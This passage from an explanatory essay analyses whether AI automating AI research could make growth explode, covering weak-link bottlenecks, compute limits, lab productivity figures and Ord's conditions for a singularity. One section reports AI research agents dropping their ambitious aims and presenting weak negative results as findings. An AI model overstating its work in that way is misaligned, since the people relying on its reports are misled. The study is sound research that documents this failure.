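Fully automating software research contributes the 1, which would put the model exactly on the borderline. With a fixed stock of chips, software would then improve exponentially. But the growing supply of AI labour also does a little chip research and ordinary production, so chips improve and companies can afford more of them. With more and better chips, AI does more software research, so software progress speeds up.

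Automating even five per cent of chip research would matter. If AI labour grew a thousandfold, the effective effort in chip research would rise by 41 per cent (1,000 to the power of 0.05 is 1.41). With βH at 0.2, chips would eventually be 5.6 times as good.

The condition determines whether growth explodes, but not when. In the growth equation, doubling the initial growth rate halves the time to infinity. AI software and chips already improve much faster than the economy grows, so a model that starts from those trends can reach infinity in years, while one that starts from 2 per cent growth might take centuries.

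The six years begin once AI has taken over software research, so the simulation isn't a forecast for 2032. It assumes that research produces progress in the same way however far technology advances. It also assumes that cycles of the feedback loop keep getting shorter, which Ord disputes.

Even in this scenario, most of the economy might look fairly ordinary until shortly before the singularity. With AI doing only 5 per cent of production and general research, AI labour would have to grow about ten-trillion-fold to raise total output tenfold. Software and chips would be changing beyond recognition while output responded weakly. Output in the model does go to infinity, on the same date as every other quantity, but growth statistics would give little warning.

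### If research is harder than the model assumes

Neither βS nor βH is known precisely. Raising them has quite different effects on the thresholds and on the six-year simulation.

| βS | βH | Threshold, everywhere equally | Threshold, software and hardware research | Threshold, hardware research only | Sum in the six-year simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% | 1.33 |
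| 2 | 0.2 | 14% | 18% | 20% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 20% | 29% | 40% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 28% | 50% | Borderline at 100% | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 67% | Borderline at 100% | 0.63 |

The low thresholds depend on the value of βH. If βH is 1 instead of 0.2, the 13 per cent threshold more than doubles, and automating hardware research alone is no longer enough to make growth explode. A higher βS barely changes the thresholds.

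The simulation's result depends mainly on software. If βS is 2, the sum falls to 0.83 and growth doesn't explode, even though AI does all software research. The threshold is a βS of about 1.5. A higher βH matters much less, since the sum would still be 1.08 if chips never improved again.

The evidence on βS is disputed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the pace of software progress with the growth in research effort behind it, and finds that software has probably improved faster. That implies a βS below 1, in which case fully automating software research would by itself make progress accelerate. But the comparison measures effort by the number of human researchers. If their computing power was also growing, it produced some of the progress attributed to the researchers, and the true βS is higher.

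Past progress in hardware may be a poor guide to the future. A βH of 0.2 reflects a period when the industry kept finding ways to fit more transistors on a chip. As components approach the size of atoms, further improvement may take much more effort. Chip researchers also need factories and expensive equipment to test their designs, which extra AI labour doesn't supply.

### Why unlimited AI labour might not help much

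The explosion condition also rests on a generous assumption about how tasks combine. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, and the condition assumes it equals one. If AI does 13 per cent of research tasks, a millionfold increase in AI labour then raises effective research effort sixfold. Each further millionfold increase raises it sixfold again, without limit, even though the people doing the other 87 per cent of the tasks work no faster.

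Suppose instead that σ is 0.5, and that a drug company's output depends equally on designing drugs and on testing them in patients. Measure each task so that the company now does one unit of both and produces one unit of output. Its output is then

output = 2 / (1/design + 1/testing)

If AI increases the amount of design while testing stays the same, output rises as follows.

| Amount of design | Output |
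|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 2 |

Unlimited design only doubles the company's output. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in design, and going from 100 units to infinity adds about 1 per cent. The company needs more testing, which AI that designs drugs better doesn't supply. With σ at 0.5, unlimited AI labour in 13 per cent of research tasks would raise research effort by at most 15 per cent.

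In Benjamin Jones's (2025) model of research, progress depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. At the drug company, making AI better at design soon stops helping because testing is still the bottleneck, but output could rise again if AI took over part of the testing.

### What Jones and Tonetti estimate

Jones and Tonetti call these bottlenecks "weak links", since a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. They generalise the example into a formula. If unlimited AI labour does tasks that now account for a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

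(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the US economy. Unlimited free software would raise output by 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider automating all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of labour's income and so a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 19 per cent, though their draft gives 18. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same 19 per cent from Charles Jones's published article, but describes the automated work as half of the economy's inputs. For that share, the formula would give 35 per cent.

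The gain in output depends heavily on σ. Unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 50 per cent if σ is 0.5 and more than triple it if σ is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti base their 0.3 partly on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly put that elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ should be lower than that elasticity because the studies include cases where machines took over new tasks, whereas σ describes what happens when the division of tasks stays the same.

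Their other evidence is the income from computers, which peaked at 4.3 per cent of the output of US businesses around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 per cent. Computing power grew enormously over those years, but its price fell faster than its use rose, as the weak-links account predicts. If computing power had been a good substitute for everything else, companies would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

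US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist points out that someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might have expected a transformed economy, but growth continued at 2 per cent for another half-century. This record is a good reason to doubt predictions of rapid growth based only on how impressive a technology is. It is weaker evidence about a technology that can do almost all human work, because none of those earlier inventions could.

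Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. In one version, machines improve at the rate they have across US business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at their tasks. Growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

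In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones gave a faster path, with growth reaching 13 per cent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives 2040 as the date for that figure.

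So Jones and Tonetti accept that growth could explode. Their explosion is slow because some tasks still need people, not because they are pessimistic about research. In the fast version, 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes machines about 3.3 per cent better throughout the economy, not far below the 5 per cent that a βH of 0.2 gives for chips alone.

### How firm are these estimates?

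Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of their loops in a single number, Φ, which again has a threshold of one. Φ is 2.06 in the fast version and 0.95 in the slow one. Below the threshold, long-run growth in income per person is Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth. With *n* at 1 per cent a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives growth of 19 per cent a year, although the economy takes far more than a century to reach that rate. A Φ of 0.9 would give 9 per cent.

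The slow version is therefore very close to the borderline, and its position depends on a shaky measurement. To calculate how quickly machines have taken over work, Jones and Tonetti needed the share of tasks automated in each decade since 1950. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate when machines took them over. They call this their "heroic measurement" and warn that the draft's numbers may change.

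ChatGPT's answers imply that machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. By an approximate formula in the paper, a rate of 1.75 per cent would put Φ at the threshold of one. If the true rate were half as high, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth only 1.3 per cent a year. The slow simulation is therefore more useful for showing how weak links delay acceleration than for judging which side of the threshold the economy is on.

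Another finding from the same paper supports the case for rapid growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth (growth in output beyond what extra labour and capital explain) up to 2023. Most of the gains came from using machines for more tasks, though this result also relies on ChatGPT's estimates. If AI can automate new tasks much faster than earlier machines did, historical growth rates are a poor guide to its effects.

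### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. When AI takes over a task, it removes a bottleneck, and the people who did that task can move to the remaining ones. If 100 people are split evenly among ten tasks and AI takes over five, each of the other five gets 20 people instead of ten.

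Jones and Tonetti's equations can be used to calculate how fast AI must automate tasks to keep output growing. Suppose AI labour is unlimited wherever AI can do the work, while the number of people and their skill at each task stay the same. The remaining human tasks then limit output. With σ at 0.3, each halving of those tasks multiplies that limit by about 2.7. For output to keep growing, AI must keep taking over a certain share of the remaining human tasks.

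| Yearly growth in output | Share of remaining human tasks AI must take over each year, if σ is 0.3 | The same, if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 20% | 12% | 9% |
| 30% | 17% | 12% |
| 100% | 38% | 29% |

According to ChatGPT's estimates, the share of tasks in US business done by people fell from 67 per cent in 1950 to 19 per cent in 2023, or by about 1.7 per cent a year. That is about the rate of decline that 2 per cent economic growth requires. Growth of 30 per cent a year would require a rate roughly ten times as high, about 17 per cent a year, at which the decline that took 73 years would take about seven.

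Even if AI took over 17 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, growth would hold steady at 30 per cent rather than explode. After 25 years, people would be doing about 1 per cent of the tasks they do now. Growth would keep accelerating only if the share of remaining tasks that AI takes over each year kept rising. If people get no better at their own tasks, output can go to infinity at a finite date only if AI has taken over every task by then.

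Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may go on doing some work for decades, such as calming a confused patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. If 5 per cent of tasks always needed people and σ were 0.3, unlimited automation of the rest would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. For the first 75 years of their slow simulation, a future with such permanent weak links is indistinguishable from one that ends in an explosion.

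Software research could overcome its bottlenecks sooner than the rest of the economy, because most of the work happens on computers. An AI company that no longer needed people to choose experiments or judge results would still need chips and electricity, but human labor would no longer limit its research, even while hospitals and building sites still depended on people. The six-year simulation relies on this kind of uneven automation.

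The two sides agree on much of the mathematics and differ mainly about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining work. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to the importance economists give to weak links. Bayesian Investor accepts much of what Charles Jones says but expects automation to come earlier than Jones's scenarios allow, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Jones gives self-driving cars as an example of how long automation can take. Driverless cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving.

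## Is AI speeding up AI research enough to sustain acceleration?

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so AI is already helping to improve AI. Whether this feedback loop can keep speeding up without more staff or chips depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the research behind the next one. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough first calculation and concluded that the loop was still too weak for that, though it was probably getting stronger.

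### A test with three factors

Their test multiplies three numbers. If the product is above one, AI progress accelerates even with outside inputs held fixed.

- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while laboratories' staff and their computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. Equal growth rates give a return of 1.
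- The response of research effort to AI capability, *e*, is the proportional increase in effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Almost no data exist for *e*.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. Past models gained about 4.5 ECI points for each doubling of training compute (the computing power used to train them), which is 6.5 times the natural logarithm of 2. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms helps as much.

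The condition is therefore 1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1, so *e* has to be above about 0.15. At that threshold, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises AI's score by 0.065 points. Each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, so effort rises by about 1 per cent, which eventually improves algorithms by another 1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

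To estimate *e*, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which makes the product about 0.56.

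| Gain in research effort over 16 points | *e* | 1 × *e* × 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 11.7 times | 0.15 | 1 |

The first two rows match the range of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey. By either survey's estimates, the feedback loop falls well short of the threshold.

Even with a product below one, AI can make algorithms improve much faster while laboratories keep adding people and chips. In this model, a constant product of 0.56 would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without AI's help (1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3), but the pace would then level off.

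### How far to trust the calculation

The fourfold figure is probably too high. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and Cunningham and colleagues call an overestimate very likely. The figure also covers only the engineers' own productivity. Research needs computing power as well as people, so doubling each engineer's output less than doubles total research effort. The calculation also combines evidence from different models, since the survey accompanied the release of Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point lead is that of Opus 4.8.

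The estimated return to research could be too high or too low. Published estimates of algorithmic progress run from 1.5 times a year for small models to ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. If the true figure is ten, and research effort tripled each year as assumed, the return is about 2.1 and the fourfold case gives a product of 1.18, which is above the threshold. But research effort may have grown faster than that, which would make the return lower. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power that went to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows how large that share is now.

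Two people who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" in their METR note. They consider the link from capability to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect *e* to increase, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the product over those eight would be 1.13. The laboratories don't report productivity for each model, so published data can't show whether this happened.

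### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that Claude "leads" rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this as work that AI completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision. This share does not measure how much faster the research is going. If Claude did 26 per cent of a fixed workload instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the workload would be finished about 1.35 times as fast.

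Under Amdahl's law, the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude produced more code. Claude may also be running experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, which would raise its share of the work by more than it raises progress.

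Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better in 64 per cent of the comparisons in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This is more relevant to the research loop than counting lines of code, since choosing what to try next is one of the things people still do. But the 64 per cent figure doesn't measure how much the better decisions mattered. A laboratory would gain little if Claude did better on minor choices and worse on the few that determined a project's success.

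Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed from Claude. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this estimate. Its guess is that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, so a true fourfold speed-up would already come close. The disagreement is partly about what Anthropic's engineers meant by being four times as productive. Someone who gets four times as much code written may feel four times as productive without finishing a research project four times as fast.

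OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. Such a system could save a lot of labour, but it could meet OpenAI's definition without speeding up progress.

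These measures have different definitions, and each company chooses what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, judges the existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### A test by outside researchers

Most tests of AI's research ability ask it to improve a number, such as the speed of a training run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on something closer to a whole research project. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for chips and full web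 access. The original researchers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors took, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

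AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults along the way, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This suggests that they needed better judgement about how to act on criticism more than additional criticism.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model or agent program. Stronger models have come out since. Still, the test supports the idea that people remain a bottleneck in AI research, because agents can build and run experiments faster than they can decide which ones matter.

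### Is progress already accelerating?

A strongly accelerating loop should eventually show up in benchmark results. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* judged in 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. ECI scores support this so far. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose only slightly faster, by about 16 points a year, between GPT-5 in August 2025 (150) and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (167). Ramez Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) also interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

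AI may be helping research even if scores grow steadily, because improvements may be getting harder to find and progress might have slowed without it. But steady growth is hard to reconcile with a feedback loop already well past the threshold for sustained acceleration.

### The case for an explosion

The Chan paper has more than 20 authors, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They accept that AI has not reached the threshold. Their argument is about what will happen once AI can do all or nearly all of the research, which they think is possible within a few years.

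Chan and colleagues first argue that AI could do the work of far more researchers than the leading companies employ. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models produce) a day. In one set of tests, a model used about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of a human researcher's work. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which still leaves at least two million, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

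To sustain acceleration, such a workforce would have to improve AI fast enough to outweigh diminishing returns. To judge whether it would, Chan and colleagues use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of *r*, the quantity Forethought also uses, for three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of one. From the average of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. If the pattern never broke, which they consider physically impossible, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months.

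The data behind this strong result are weak. In two of the three areas, the plausible range for *r* extends below one. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers. As in Forethought's comparison, growth in computing power may have made *r* look too high. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the estimates could also be too low because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

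Training time is also a problem. By the third doubling, software quality would be doubling in about 2.6 months, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Laboratories could get round this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by making training itself more efficient, but nobody knows how far either method can go.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress without assuming full automation. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does per chip on those tasks. If the number of chips is fixed, both have to improve quickly to sustain acceleration.

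Suppose a laboratory's AI becomes able to do twice as many kinds of task but no more efficient. The same chips then have to cover twice as many tasks, so there is less AI labour for each. If the AI becomes far more efficient but can't do any new tasks, the people doing the remaining ones soon hold everything up. Progress therefore accelerates only if the slower of the two has a return above one:

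efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When AI technology improves by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of human-only tasks falls by μ per cent. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, which means halving the share of human-only tasks raises the limit on research about sixfold.

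He estimates the capability return from the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. His central estimate is 3.45, well above one. He puts the efficiency return at only 1.07, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52. When he ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, 49 per cent of the runs produced an explosion.

The 49 per cent figure assumes that the model is right and that these returns stay constant, so it is not quite the probability of an explosion. In the simulations, the rate of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress exploded, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Better data on how quickly AI becomes more efficient would therefore be more useful than another count of how much code it writes.

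### Could a shortage of computing power stop it?

Tadepalli counts the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out the chips those researchers need for experiments and training new models. If testing ideas takes much more computing power than generating them, millions of AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. They used estimates of staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If laboratories responded by using much more of it per employee, that suggests the two can replace each other.

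In the first model, the estimated elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is 2.58. Anything above one means that extra labour can make up for scarce computing power, so an explosion remains possible. The second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and its estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

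To illustrate the second model, suppose a laboratory has enough chips for ten experiments at the scale of its largest AI model. If that AI model becomes ten times as large and the laboratory gets no more chips, it can run only one experiment at the new scale, however many AI researchers it has. More efficient algorithms don't solve this, because the laboratory would use them in the larger model too.

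Neither estimate is solid. The data cover only 27 combinations of company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much computing power for research as for training. That ratio came from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments used about nine times as much computing power as the final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, the second model could be badly wrong. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when the price of computing power is calculated differently.

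Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already learn a lot about large models from much smaller ones. If small experiments are good enough, researchers can run more of them on a fixed stock of chips. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, a constant advantage isn't enough. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones behave as the models grew.

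The gains from better algorithms may also depend on computing power. One study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to trace the source of these gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested this way accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

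Much larger gains appeared as the models grew. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about eight times less computing power than an older design called the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By extending such trends to the scale of models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

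If most progress is like this, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would benefit less from new algorithms than the historical record suggests. It might also overlook the best ones, because an idea that works very well at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test. However, the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny fraction of what leading models have, so the results for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. The study also leaves out everything invented since then, including most methods for training models to reason.

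Cunningham and colleagues counter that laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. Researchers who knew they would never get more chips would look for algorithms that made better use of small training runs, as universities already do. There could be many such algorithms that nobody has had much reason to look for.

In practice, the stock of chips isn't fixed, and the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. The research loop can therefore speed up with help from the investment loop, even if it couldn't do so alone. In that case, it would slow down if data-centre construction did. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

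### Faster AI research without a faster economy

Even if AI research did accelerate, the acceleration might not spread to much of the economy. The research loop needs only the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms, not the "broad" ones that matter in nursing, selling houses or running a factory. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

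Software, games and mathematics are good candidates because a computer can check the answer. An agent trying to speed up a program can test a thousand changes in a night and keep the ones that work, but one trying to improve the treatment of back pain has to wait for patients to recover and then work out whether the treatment was the reason. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about biology, where AI may have to learn from slower, more expensive experiments.

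Cunningham and colleagues express the difference with one extra number. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes the yearly improvement 1.2 per cent larger, so algorithmic progress is accelerating. Suppose it also makes further improvements 0.3 per cent less useful for broad abilities. The total for broad abilities is 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, which is below one, so growth in broad abilities slows while AI research speeds up.

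Progress can also be uneven inside a laboratory, where AI may improve one step of training while another remains a bottleneck. Some steps are close to their limits. For example, a program that already uses chips at 50 per cent of their capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the steps it is good at, and further progress then depends on the other steps catching up.

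METR found this pattern even in an experiment with an easily checked task: speeding up the training of a small language model. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but after a few thousand dollars they had almost stopped finding more. Human experts cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and they ran out of ideas much more slowly.

Even if AI progress accelerates only on benchmarks at first, the acceleration could spread to practical work and begin to affect the economy. For example, agents trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make AI learn a new job from a few examples, as people do. A 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, showed little sign of an economic effect. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, and on average they expected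 it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

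## Could growth really approach infinity, and could an observer tell?

In 1960 the journal *Science* published a forecast that the world's population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, an expert in cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had fitted a curve to 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years. They warned that people's descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. On that day about 8.3 billion people were alive, according to Geekweek's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026), and the United Nations expected the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084.

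The curve was a hyperbola, on which the population doubles each time the number of years left before it becomes infinite halves. About 67 years were left in 1960 and half as many in 1993, so the population on the curve doubles between those dates. It doubles again by 2010 and again by 2018, and it passes 60 trillion a day before the curve reaches infinity.

Antena 3's *„Apocalipsa* (2026) explains that von Foerster and his students expected such growth because they thought people, unlike other animals, could cooperate to solve problems, so crowding might help a population grow. Michael Kremer's 1993 model, in which population and invention drive each other, gave a fuller account. Ord notes that in Kremer's data, which go back a million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. The yearly increase is then roughly proportional to the square of the population.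 This is the growth equation with *r* = 2, and its solution is von Foerster's hyperbola.

According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the forecast was closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the population fell behind the curve only from about 1993. But growth had stopped accelerating much earlier. On this hyperbola the yearly growth rate is one divided by the number of years left, or 1.5 per cent in 1960, 2 per cent in 1977 and 3 per cent in 1993. The real growth rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then fell. Because the real rate was higher than the curve's at first, the population ran ahead of the forecast, and the curve took until the 1990s to catch up. Anyone who compared only the totals would have noticed the change about 25 years late.

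Birth rates fell to slightly less than half their 1960 level, about what von Foerster and his students had recommended, even though the population hadn't run out of food or space. The feedback loop between output and population had broken, which would have been hard to predict from two thousand years of world totals.

### Accelerating for ever without a singularity

A model that predicts infinity can still be useful. Ord's standard is that it should fit a substantial stretch of history better than equally simple alternatives, and von Foerster's curve arguably did. But a good fit to accelerating growth doesn't establish that the growth will reach infinity, because some quantities accelerate forever and are still finite at every date.

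In the growth equation, the yearly increase is a power of *A*. Ord replaces the power with any function *f*(*A*). Climbing a small step d*A* then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), and adding up the steps gives the time needed to reach infinity:

*T* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from the starting value of *A* to infinity

If *T* is finite, there is a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and adds that *f* must stay positive as *A* grows, since otherwise *A* would stop growing. For the ordinary growth equation, *T* is finite whenever *r* is above one, so any faster-than-exponential growth in that equation ends in a singularity. Other functions behave differently, and the table approximates four of them with simple rules for how long each doubling takes, starting with a first doubling of one year.

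| Yearly increase is proportional to | Time for the *n*th doubling | Years for 10 doublings | Years for 1,000 | Years for a million | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1 year | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Never |
| *A* log *A* | 1/*n* years | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | Never |
| *A* (log *A*)² | 1/*n*² years | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| *A*² | Half the previous time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

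If *A* increases at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*, each doubling is faster than the one before, and the growth rate rises without limit. But the doubling times add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, a sum with no upper limit, so *A* never reaches infinity in finite time. Economists would call this a Type I explosion. With one more factor of log *A*, *A* would reach infinity within 20 months.

Ord thinks the number of AI researchers, *A*, could grow at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*. This would happen if each of the *A* researchers contributed to increasing *A* in proportion to log *A*, because researchers learn a little from one another. Kurzweil had made the same argument in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He preferred this form because it avoids a singularity, and he found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing,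 from a finite world". This form gives doubly exponential growth, which Kurzweil believed he could already see in long-run data.

Few functions behave this way, though. If ideas get even slightly harder to find, growth becomes slower than exponential. Ord says he would treat this case as a footnote if feedback were really continuous.

### Loops that take time

A new AI model has to finish training before it can help train its successor, but in a continuous equation, every improvement immediately helps produce the next one.

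Suppose a feedback loop takes a year to complete and adds *A*² to *A* each time. Starting from 1, *A* goes to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. After ten years it has 209 digits, but it is still finite. In the continuous version, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², *A* reaches infinity after one year, when the yearly version has only reached 2.

If every trip takes a year, the total stays finite at any given date, whatever rule sets the size of the steps, because only a finite number of trips fit in before that date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the trips get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, such as a day.

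Ord's main theorem gives the exact requirement for infinity. If *T*ₙ is the length of the *n*th trip (its generation time) and Δ*A*ₙ is the improvement it brings, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, and

Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … is infinite

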